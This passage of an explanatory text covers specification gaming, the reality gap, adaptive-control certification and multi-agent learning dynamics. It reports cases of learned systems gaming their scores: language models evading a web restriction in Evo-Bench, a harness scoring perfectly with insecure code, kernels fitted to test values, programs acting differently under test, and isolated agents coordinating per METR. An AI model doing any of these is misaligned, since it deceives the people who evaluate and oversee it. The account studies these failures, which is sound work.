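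Repairs can also open new loopholes. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers and stood still. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures then appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and when they toppled, the foot of the pole swung up. In another experiment, researchers limited the processor time that evolved programs could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever.

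Repairs do work eventually. Lehman and colleagues report that the program-repair experiments, including the one with the sleeping programs, produced properly debugged software once the researchers had changed the score or forbidden certain behaviour. The number of rounds this takes matters because, although each round in a simulator just uses some computing time, people outside one could be hurt before the repairs are finished. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents by reinforcement learning rather than evolution, gives an idea of how many fixes may be needed. Its developers audited their training environments before they began, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, some for leaked answers and some for broken tasks.

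Models can also evade the safeguards meant to stop them from cheating. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the software around another model, reports three main forms of cheating and adds a control for each. It separates the search from the scoring code so that no candidate can alter its own score, and it restricts what the models can retrieve from the web so that they can't look up answers. The third form of cheating was evading that web restriction.

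### Several objectives at once

The engineer can score pallets and collisions separately instead of combining them in one number. The algorithm then discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controller with 18 pallets and one collision survives, as does the one with 12 pallets and none, and she can choose between them. This avoids the problem of a badly chosen weight, but it doesn't help if an objective is a poor measure of what she cares about.

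*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that evolved a harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools, for writing secure code. On 30 test tasks the original harness scored 46.7. One evolved version scored 100, with every program working and every attack blocked, but inspection showed that its code was not secure. In runs with another search method, the instructions of candidate harnesses repeatedly included the pattern of crashes in the test tasks. *Harmony Harness* recommends keeping security as a separate objective and judging it on tasks that the search has never used for selection. Fresh tasks expose a harness that has memorised the old ones, but they would still miss a weakness that neither the old nor the new tasks test for.

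### Safety knowledge inside the search

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) of Delft University of Technology trained neural networks to follow pitch and roll commands in a Cessna Citation II simulation whose model was validated on flight data. Each network moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder by up to 10° in either direction. Their algorithm, SERL, combines a population of 10 or 50 evolving networks with one reinforcement learning agent. The agent learns from a shared record of all their flights, and after each generation a copy of the agent replaces the least fit network.

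The score deducts points for every deviation from the commanded attitude and never adds any during flight. If that were the whole score, a network could lose fewer points by crashing early. A crash penalty proportional to the time left in the 20-second flight removes this advantage.

A second safety measure changes how mutation works. The algorithm collects situations in which the aircraft's next state had an angle of attack of at least 11°, close to a stall, or a roll of at least 60°, which tended to end in an unstable spiral. It then calculates how strongly each weight of the network influences the controls in those situations. If $s_i$ is that influence for weight $i$, the mutation is roughly

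$$\theta'_i = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

with the same symbols as in the warehouse search. A weight with ten times the influence changes in steps a tenth as large, so offspring tend to keep their parent's behaviour near a stall and vary more elsewhere.

Gavra and van Kampen compared SERL with TD3, a reinforcement learning method without evolution, in ten cases: the normal flight condition, six faults, two other combinations of speed and altitude, and a wind gust with noisy sensors. SERL followed the commands more closely in nine of the ten. With an elevator at 30% of its normal effectiveness, the population of 50 had 6.4% less error than TD3, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the rudder jammed at 15°, TD3 did better than the best network from the population of 50 by 6.1% and the best from the population of 10 by 16.5%. The population of 50 also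 needed five million training steps, while TD3 needed one million.

This is good evidence that evolution can produce controllers that tolerate faults they did not meet in training, but weaker evidence about safety. The nine wins are in tracking error, not the number of stalls, and a comparison with TD3 cannot separate the effect of the cautious mutation from that of having a population. Gavra and van Kampen state that their operator only discourages unsafe exploration and gives the offspring no safety guarantees. The operator is also cautious about only two conditions, which two engineers chose using their knowledge of how aircraft behave. If some rapid movement of the rudder could overload the tail at a small angle of attack and a shallow roll, the operator would not make mutation any more cautious there.

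### Varying the tests

Many exploits depend on a regularity that the experimenters left in by accident. In one experiment collected by Lehman and colleagues, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks did very well while using almost none of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could succeed by eating every other object. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

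Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when these inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The rates still rose, because some programs now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skips them half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test and can copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking the copying rate along each line of descent in the normal environment.

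Lange and colleagues' replacement for KernelBench likewise tests each kernel from several starting states and, where the task allows, with different inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that language models often wrote kernels that worked only for specific test values, and added tests to catch them. It acknowledges that a model could in principle anticipate its fixed tests, and suggests having a language model read each kernel and invent inputs that would make it fail.

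Varying the conditions is probably the most useful of these remedies, because it can remove many accidental regularities at once. But someone still has to decide what to vary. An engineer who varies floor friction, loads and pedestrians' paths, but never the temperature, would miss a fault like the one in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

### Human review

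People can recognise faults that they would never have thought to exclude in advance. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the score. The results scored very highly, but an expert rejected them immediately because they showed chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

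This worked because the error was visible and the reviewer knew the subject. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object and fooled its human reviewers. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found it inefficient to read programs of more than 1,000 lines, and relied on charts, pictures and summaries written by a language model. One said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The steering controller's reviewer has 200 numbers she cannot interpret and as many hours of simulated driving as she is willing to watch.

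A reviewer is also more likely to accept at least one exploit the more of them the search produces. If she recognises 95% of exploits and reviews twenty different ones, the chance that she accepts at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. She will tend to accept the ones that look most like good solutions.

### Hazards that nobody has named

Let $m(c)$ be everything the score, the tests and the reviewer register about a controller $c$. Controllers with the same $m(c)$ rank equally, like the two that scored 9 in the warehouse search, even if one is dangerous in a way that nobody measured. A penalty, a second objective, a new test condition and a more attentive reviewer all enlarge $m$, but each adds only what a person has thought of or at least recognised on sight. Adding a mathematical proof to the fitness function has the same limitation, because someone has to state the property to prove.

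If an unmeasured hazard is unrelated to the score, selection leaves it to chance. A hazard that raises the score is worse, because selection favours it. For example, a vehicle that cuts close round blind corners saves time and so delivers more pallets. If no pedestrian ever steps out from behind a rack in the simulator, the search will favour vehicles that cut corners, and the behaviour will spread at the rate calculated above.

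An engineer can, however, penalise one broad physical quantity to cover a whole class of accidents without naming each one. If she penalises speed wherever the vehicle cannot see far ahead, the penalty covers corners, doorways and stacked pallets, including arrangements she has never seen. She still has to choose the quantity, and penalising speed does not stop a vehicle from parking across a fire exit.

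## Why a controller behaves differently after it leaves the simulator

A penalty on speed near blind corners protects people only if the real vehicle drives much as the simulated one did. On a real floor, dust weakens the brakes, scanner readings jitter and motors respond slightly late. Engineers call the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the physical machine the reality gap. A second difference can appear months after delivery if the controller keeps changing in service. In both cases, the customer's machine behaves differently from the one the manufacturer assessed.

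### How a controller comes to depend on its simulator

Every simulator has errors, and selection favours the controllers that these errors flatter. Let a controller's simulated score be $S = R + E$, where $R$ is the score it would get on a real vehicle and $E$ is the simulator's error for that controller. Suppose that $R$ and $E$ vary independently from controller to controller, both with a bell-shaped distribution, and with standard deviations of 2 pallets and 1 pallet. If a controller scores $x$ pallets above the average in simulation, its expected lead on a real floor is

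$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2}\,x = 0.8\,x.$$

The best of 40,000 such controllers would score about 9.4 pallets above the average in simulation and about 7.5 in reality. Nearly 2 pallets of its lead come from the simulator's errors, and a bigger search would increase that number, because it would find a winner with a higher score. (An evolutionary search doesn't draw its candidates independently, so the figures are only illustrative.)

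Sometimes a controller's whole behaviour depends on an error in the simulator. Suppose the simulated scanner always reads exactly 1.50 m to a rack post at the point where a vehicle should turn. A controller that turns on any reading between 1.49 and 1.51 m never misses a corner in simulation. If the real scanner's error has a standard deviation of 3 cm, a single reading at the turning point falls within that range only about 26% of the time, and the vehicle drives past most of its corners.

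### Thompson's circuit

Running the search on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the hardware on the test bench has its own peculiarities. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) gives the best-known example.

The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by settling its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, a reconfigurable chip with 64 × 64 small logic cells. Software can set what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits completely describe its configuration.

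An engineer would normally time the incoming wave against a clock, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes a signal on within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to distinguish, and many people thought the task impossible.

The search kept a population of 50 bit strings. A computer configured the real chip with each string, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. Thompson had to calibrate this formula so that a circuit that copied its input to its output scored zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

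No circuit in the first population could do the task at all. Halfway through, the output showed waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. From about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible error.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. He traced every wire that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells. Next, a program fixed cells at a constant value one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no path to the output. When Thompson fixed one of these, the circuit's performance collapsed. He suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Neither effect appears in the logic diagram that an engineer would use to check the design.

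During the search, the chip was at 31 °C, give or take 5 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit had no time reference except the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

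Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson expected the circuit to fail on a second chip of the same type, but he did not test this in the 1996 study. The evidence that the circuit depends on its individual chip is therefore a small loss after a move of a few millimetres, plus a sound physical reason to expect worse elsewhere.

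### Three ways to narrow the gap

The first remedy is to add a random error, or noise, to each simulated scanner reading. The controller with the 2 cm window then misses corners during the search and is eliminated, while controllers that turn over a wider range of readings survive. Too much noise makes the sensors useless, and selection then favours controllers that ignore them.

Noise of this kind changes from one reading to the next, but the effect of a worn brake persists. Randomised simulation therefore draws new physical conditions, such as braking strength, floor friction and motor delay, for each run. If braking strength varies between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s², a vehicle at top speed needs between 2.1 and 3.5 m to stop. A controller that copes with the whole range has to leave 3.5 m, even on a vehicle that needs only 2.6 m, so it delivers fewer pallets. The method also depends on the engineer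 choosing a range that includes the real value, and a controller can score well on average but fail at one end of the range.

Thompson proposed the same idea for hardware. He wanted to score every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and select for good performance on all of them. He thought this would probably work, but he was not certain, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

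Transferability scoring uses a few real trials to guide a simulated search. The engineer runs perhaps 20 of the 40,000 controllers on a real vehicle and measures how much each one's behaviour differs from its behaviour in simulation. A statistical model then estimates this difference for the other controllers from their similarity to the tested ones, and the search favours controllers with a high score and a small estimated difference. This steers the search away from manoeuvres that the simulator models inaccurately, including some that would have worked well on a real floor. The estimates are least reliable for controllers unlike any of the 20 tested.

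The warehouse results of 2025 and 2026 don't measure how well these methods work. Zheng and colleagues tested their routing system only in simulation, and Amazon's DeepFleet learned from records of real robots rather than from a simulator.

### How a controller changes in service

A controller that keeps learning on the real machine can correct errors left over from the simulator, but it can also unlearn behaviour that was already correct.

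One way is drift. Suppose each vehicle estimates its own braking strength and updates the estimate once a second. While it cruises at a steady speed, it gets no information about its brakes, so each update adds only noise. If the steps are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.002 m/s², then after 10,000 of them, in just under three hours, the estimate has wandered by

$$0.002 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.2\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

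If a vehicle's controller estimates its braking at 1.2 m/s² when the true value is 1.0, it allows 2.3 m to stop but needs 2.6 m. About one vehicle in six, or eight of the fifty, would have an estimate at least that much too high. The usual remedy is to update the estimate only when the data contain useful information, in this case when the vehicle brakes.

Learning something new can also erase something old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the routing table from the first section, an update for aisle 4 doesn't change the entry for aisle 7, but a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. For example, a weight might need to be 1.0 for a loaded vehicle and 0.4 for an empty one, with a learning rule that moves it a tenth of the way to the better value on each trip. After twenty consecutive empty trips, the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.47. The vehicle then handles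 its next load almost as if it were empty, though it passed every test with loads before delivery.

The third problem is that a controller influences the data it learns from. Vehicles that avoid aisle 4 collect no data on whether it has cleared. Occasional random detours solve that problem, but vehicles can also affect the data by changing how people behave. If pedestrians step aside whenever a vehicle comes close, the vehicle records many close passes and no contacts. A controller that learns from these records may pass even closer and eventually hit someone who doesn't hear the vehicle coming.

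### The X-15 accident

The most serious accident on record with an adaptive controller happened long before modern machine learning. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, an American rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

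The aircraft's controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gain, the number that fixes how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. In thin air the surfaces have little effect and the gain has to be high, whereas in dense air a high gain makes the aircraft oscillate. A simplified model shows why. If $x_n$ is the error at one step, $K$ the gain and $b$ the effect of the surfaces, then

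$$x_{n+1} = (1 - Kb)\,x_n.$$

With $Kb = 0.5$, each correction halves the error. If $b$ rises tenfold during the descent and $K$ stays the same, $Kb$ becomes 5, and each correction produces an error four times as large in the opposite direction. In a real aircraft, the swings stop growing when the control surfaces are moving as fast as they can, but they may continue at that size in what engineers call a limit cycle.

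According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 adaptive controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then kept that oscillation below a preset size. The controller flew 65 times and worked well enough that NASA considered the X-15 carrying it better for flights out of the atmosphere than the two X-15s with conventional fixed-gain control.

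The X-15's controller had run into a reality gap. Engineers had studied the design on analogue computers and flown a similar system in an F-101 fighter. When they connected the real equipment to a full-size X-15 control rig, they found far more slack in the mechanism than in the F-101's. The slack hid the small oscillations that the controller relied on, so the gain could stay too high during a descent. The engineers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Electrical noise and strong pilot commands could also push the gain too low.

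About a minute into the last flight, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. Staff in the control room had no display of heading and told Adams that he was in "real good shape". He entered a spin at 230,000 feet and came out of it at 118,000 feet in an upside-down dive. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he had a good chance of recovering from the dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle and failed to reduce its gain as the air thickened. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so commands for one axis could leave no available movement for the other. The aircraft broke apart less than half a minute after the spin ended.

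According to NASA's summary of the accident board's findings, Adams let the aircraft turn away from its heading because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo, while the electrical disturbance weakened the controls and added to his workload. The board did not blame the MH-96 for the turn, but concluded that it caused the break-up. However, the board's two main recommendations were a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo.

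Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more weight on the organisation. They trace the accident to the arcing equipment, which management had not required anyone to test under flight conditions, and argue that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground crew had aborted it at the first clear malfunctions. They consider the MH-96 a contributing factor because its design let a failure interfere with the pilot's control. They agree that its oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the MH-96 off when he changed to manual control.

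The case gives only limited support to the premise that people fail to foresee such behaviour. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known, but nobody foresaw the chain of events that brought it on after a spin. Engineers have since tried to improve the approach rather than abandon it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the fatal behaviour in a detailed simulation and offer a redesign that they call provably correct. NASA also borrowed concepts from the X-15's controller for its Space Launch System rocket, according to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

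### What the FAA's study found hard to certify

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examines whether existing rules for aircraft software could cover adaptive controllers. Engineers at NASA and Honeywell wrote it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it does not represent FAA policy. They count a system as adaptive only if it refines its parameters from feedback in operation. A controller that picks its gain from a table prepared in advance does not meet this definition, and standard methods can verify it.

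An adaptive system is hard to verify for two main reasons. First, a learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range, so nobody can show by review, test or conventional analysis that the system meets its requirements at all of them. Second, it is hard to say what the correct result of a test would be, because the expected output depends on an internal state that has changed through learning and that the tester cannot observe.

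Their recommended strategy begins with the whole aircraft system and reaches the software last:

1. Make a safety assessment, and from it a structured safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the system is safe for its use.
2. Derive design requirements from the safety case. These state when adaptation may start, the range allowed for each learned parameter, and what the system does if a parameter leaves that range.
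3. Verify the software against these requirements with the latest standards, relying more on mathematical models and proof and less on testing.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that in 2016 nobody had a technique for dividing the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes, or for measuring how many of them a set of tests had covered. Some of the modelling tools did not exist either.

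The fallback in the second step can also be a hazard. If a parameter leaves its range and the system resets it to a safe middle value, the sudden jump may disturb the aircraft. If a controller directly rewrites its own control settings, there may be no sensible value to return to, and safety would then depend entirely on analysis completed before the flight.

The study analysed only one type of design, a flight controller that adjusts its parameters using a model of the expected response. It left out genetic algorithms running in flight because they appeared extremely difficult to model.

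### Robots that evolve physically

An even harder case is a population of robots that evolves in the real world, bodies included. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*, identify three kinds of hazard. Multiplication means the robots reproduce beyond the number people want. Maladaptation means they evolve traits that help them survive or raise their score but are undesirable for people, such as blocking a charging point that other equipment needs. Domination means they gain the upper hand over humans.

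The main proposed control is to build every new robot in a central facility that people can shut down. This stops robots from multiplying on their own, but it does less about maladaptation, because closing the facility does not remove existing robots. Inspectors could examine each robot before release, but they would face the same 200 unexplained weights as before, now in a body that nobody designed.

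The technology is still far from producing a runaway population of robots. A printer made the bodies of Lipson and Pollack's evolved robots, and people fitted the motors. Later laboratory systems print a body and use a robot arm to attach ready-made motors, sensors and electronics. The stock of these parts limits the number of offspring, and no such robot can make a motor or a processor. Multiplication and domination are therefore distant concerns, but maladaptation can occur without self-reproducing robots, and the simulated searches in the previous section routinely produced it.

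### Freezing, batches or an envelope

A manufacturer who wants to limit in-service change has three main options.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the controller before delivery, which removes drift, forgetting and feedback. Wilkinson and colleagues still ask for test data independent of the training data, an analysis of the controller's behaviour between the tested points, and proof that nothing can switch the learning back on. However, the building keeps changing after the controller is frozen. If worn brakes or a dusty floor reduce braking to 0.8 m/s², a vehicle at top speed needs 3.1 m to stop, and a frozen controller set for a 2.6 m stop starts braking half a metre too late.

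The second option is to retrain in batches and approve each new version before release. In aviation, engineers already analyse how a modification affects the original safety assessment and repeat any verification the change requires. This works well for conventional software, where a change to one module may not affect the others. With a neural network, a small change to many weights can alter behaviour in almost any situation, so the manufacturer may have to repeat most of the tests, and the old version's accident-free hours no longer count in full as evidence for the new one.

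Updating in batches is also slow. Suppose the manufacturer collects data for three months and then needs six weeks to train, test and approve a new version. If the floor becomes slippery the day after one collection period ends, the vehicles drive on it for four and a half months before they receive a version trained on data from the slippery floor. Faster approval shortens the wait but leaves less time to find a fault, and a fault in an approved version reaches all fifty vehicles at once.

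The third option is to let the controller change freely within an envelope, a set of limits that the manufacturer has verified in advance. (European machinery law sets additional conditions for changes that a machine makes itself.) An envelope can remove the need to check infinitely many values. If a vehicle may learn any speed up to 1.5 m/s, the engineer needs to check only the stopping distance at 1.5 m/s, which is 1.6 m, because every lower speed gives a shorter one. The drawback is that the vehicle can never use the remaining 0.5 m/s, even in an aisle that is always empty.

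Separate limits may not be enough when parameters interact. Suppose a load tips over at a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s², where the acceleration is the speed multiplied by the turning rate. The load stays upright in a test at 1.5 m/s and 0.6 rad/s, which gives 0.9 m/s², and in another at 1 m/s and 1 rad/s, which gives 1.0 m/s². A vehicle that learns the higher value of each reaches 1.5 m/s² and drops its load, although each parameter is still within its tested range. The engineer must also limit the product, which requires knowing that the product matters. Testing every combination would take ten billion tests for a controller with ten parameters and ten test values for each.

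In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes a version of the envelope in which a certified controller takes over when the untrusted one reaches the boundary. He sees a problem when the aircraft is damaged, which is when adaptation would be most useful. The safeguard is designed for an undamaged aircraft, so a switch would have to turn it off at the right time. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and thinks pilots would never use a manual one.

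## What happens when several machines learn at once

The X-15's controller adapted to air that did not adapt to it. In a warehouse with fifty learning vehicles, much of what each vehicle has to adapt to is the behaviour of the other forty-nine, which are also adapting. For any one agent, the environment is therefore non-stationary, which means that the same action in the same situation leads to different results as the other agents' policies change. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can change even if the building stays the same and its own policy is frozen.

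Suppose each vehicle keeps its own routing table and all fifty tables start with the same values, −45 for aisle 4 and −46 for aisle 7. Driving through an aisle takes 20 s, plus 1 s for every vehicle that uses it. All fifty vehicles choose aisle 4, so each takes 70 s. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for aisle 4 falls to −47.5, and every vehicle switches to aisle 7. That trip also takes 70 s, so the estimate for aisle 7 falls to −48.4 and they all return to aisle 4. Without random detours, the fleet keeps switching indefinitely and both estimates approach −70, which is accurate for an aisle that the whole fleet uses. But if the vehicles split evenly, each trip would take 45 s.

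The proofs that a single learner will find a good policy don't cover this case, because they assume that the reward and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the action, with fixed probabilities. Under that assumption, a learner can average over many trips because the probabilities are the same on each one. In the fleet, the other forty-nine machines have changed their policies since last week, so last week's trips were made under different conditions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, concludes that agents that ignore this problem may fail to settle, except in some special settings. It adds that they often perform satisfactorily in practice, so losing the guarantee does not mean the fleet will fail.

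### Two learners that drive each other away

In the smallest example, one agent controls $x$ and tries to raise the product $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to lower it. At $x = y = 0$, neither can gain by changing its own number alone, so this point is a Nash equilibrium.

Each agent follows its own gradient, the direction in which its result improves fastest. The gradient of $xy$ is $y$ for the first agent and $x$ for the second, so with step size $\eta$ the updates are

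$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t.$$

Let $\eta = 0.1$ and start at $x = y = 1$. The first agent moves to 1.1, which would raise the product from 1 to 1.1 if $y$ stayed where it was. The second moves to 0.9, which would lower it to 0.9 if $x$ stayed where it was. Both updates are correct on that assumption, but the assumption is false, and the product ends up at 0.99. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

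$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (x_t + \eta y_t)^2 + (y_t - \eta x_t)^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2),$$

because the two cross terms cancel. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ at every step, and it doubles after

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln\sqrt{1.01}} \approx 139 \text{ steps}.$$

Each joint step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the agents' current position, so it ends slightly outside the circle on which it began. The agents therefore spiral outwards, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not prevent it. At $\eta = 0.01$ the distance from the equilibrium takes about 13,900 steps to double, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous updates diverge at any finite step size. In a real machine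 the growth would stop when a setting reached the end of its range.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied this game because it resembles a way of training image generators in which one network produces images and another tries to detect the fakes. If the two agents take turns, with the second responding to the first's new value, their distance from the equilibrium stays bounded but they keep circling. Their average position does converge to the equilibrium. This helps when the average can be used, but a vehicle that encounters a pedestrian in an aisle acts on its current policy.

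A third version does converge. Each agent first calculates where an ordinary step would take both of them, then moves from its present position using the gradient at that future point. This multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance halves about every 139 steps. But an agent can only look ahead in this way if it knows how the other one learns. If just one of the two looks ahead and the other takes ordinary steps, they circle forever again. (The combined update then preserves area, so the path can spiral neither inwards nor outwards.)

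### Cycles, chaos and games that settle

Such behaviour also occurs without gradients. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that players who always choose the best response to the others' past play fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. The paper itself identifies cycles that two standard learning rules stably return to. A stable cycle is a fairly good outcome for an engineer, because she can list the behaviours in it and check each one for hazards.

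Learning can become chaotic with only two players. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) describes work by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer in which two learners playing rock-paper-scissors behaved chaotically and never approached the equilibrium. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found cycles or chaos even when two players had only two actions each, in games whose sole equilibrium requires both players to randomise. This happened because the players adapted too quickly to each other's moves.

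Learning seems less likely to reach a stable outcome when there are more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew the payoffs of complicated games at random and calculated which learning parameters lead to a stable outcome. The range of such parameters shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. This is only weak evidence about warehouse fleets, because their payoffs are not random. Two vehicles that want the same junction, for example, are clearly in conflict but also clearly share an interest in not colliding.

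A better learning rule cannot solve the problem for every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that no rule of a very general kind leads from every starting point to the Nash equilibria of every game, even if approximate equilibria count. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), game theorists have proposed dozens of rules, but the proofs that they converge typically cover special classes such as potential games and two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The $xy$ game is itself zero-sum, so an engineer has to check the learning rule as well as the type of game.

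A potential game has a single function, the potential, that tracks everyone's interests at once: whenever one agent changes its own choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's result. Choosing between the two aisles is such a game. With $n_4$ vehicles in aisle 4 and $n_7$ in aisle 7, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_{k=1}^{n_4}(20+k) + \sum_{k=1}^{n_7}(20+k).$$

If the split is 30 to 20 and one vehicle leaves the fuller aisle for the other, its time falls from 50 s to 41 s, and $\Phi$ also falls by 9. As long as vehicles move one at a time and only to save time, every move lowers $\Phi$. There are finitely many splits, so the moves must eventually stop, with 25 vehicles in each aisle. When all fifty vehicles move together, as in the opening example, $\Phi$ does not change.

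Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea to games in which the situation changes with the agents' actions. They proved that agents reach a Nash equilibrium in such games when each follows its own gradient. They also showed that a game can look like a potential game in every situation and still not be one overall, so the engineer can't establish that the whole system is a potential game by checking each junction separately. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) includes routing games among its examples and proves convergence for a related rule if the step size is small enough.

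Experiments on road traffic are less encouraging than these theorems, which might suggest that learned routing is safe from endless switching. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated learning vehicles that choose routes among human drivers. Even in trivial cases, policies trained with standard algorithms often failed to reach an optimal solution or needed long training. These algorithms don't necessarily meet the theorems' conditions, and human drivers adapt as well. Psarou and colleagues also see no easy way to finish the learning before deployment. Nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, so training in simulation is not enough, and training on real streets could disrupt traffic and lengthen journeys.

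Even if the fleet's learning were guaranteed to converge, the vehicles could still injure people. If they are rewarded only for moving pallets, they may settle at an equilibrium in which every vehicle cuts blind corners.

### Strategies that nobody planned

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration of how far co-adapting agents can depart from expectations, a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents moved by applying force to their own bodies, and they could grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

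A round lasted 240 time steps. During the first 40% the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. After that the hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points. The reward did not mention boxes or ramps. The two teams learned against each other, and six strategies appeared in turn:

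1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million rounds, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. Ten million rounds later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
5. After 380 million rounds in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
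6. Hiders locked all the boxes first, then built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and write that the final two surprised them. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was not standing on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The exploit had been available from the start, but the seekers had no use for it until the hiders locked the ramps away. An inspector who started watching after the fourth strategy could have seen about 270 million rounds without a new kind of behaviour and still have been wrong to conclude that the learning was over.

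The people who built the simulator wrongly predicted where the sequence of strategies would end, which supports the premise that foresight fails. The number of strategies that appear also depends on details of the training. Fewer appeared when the environments were less varied, and agents trained with small batches of data never reached the fourth.

The hide-and-seek agents were simulated spheres, but competition can also produce unplanned behaviour that works on hardware. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that drones rewarded only for competing in races developed agile flight and other behaviours that nobody had specified, and that the policies transferred to real drones without further training. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that software agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated during an incident that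 July, though the incident involved no physical machines.

### Interference between agents that cannot see each other

Agents in hide-and-seek compete directly. In *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, Barnes (2021) studied agents that have separate goals, cannot perceive each other and only share a space.

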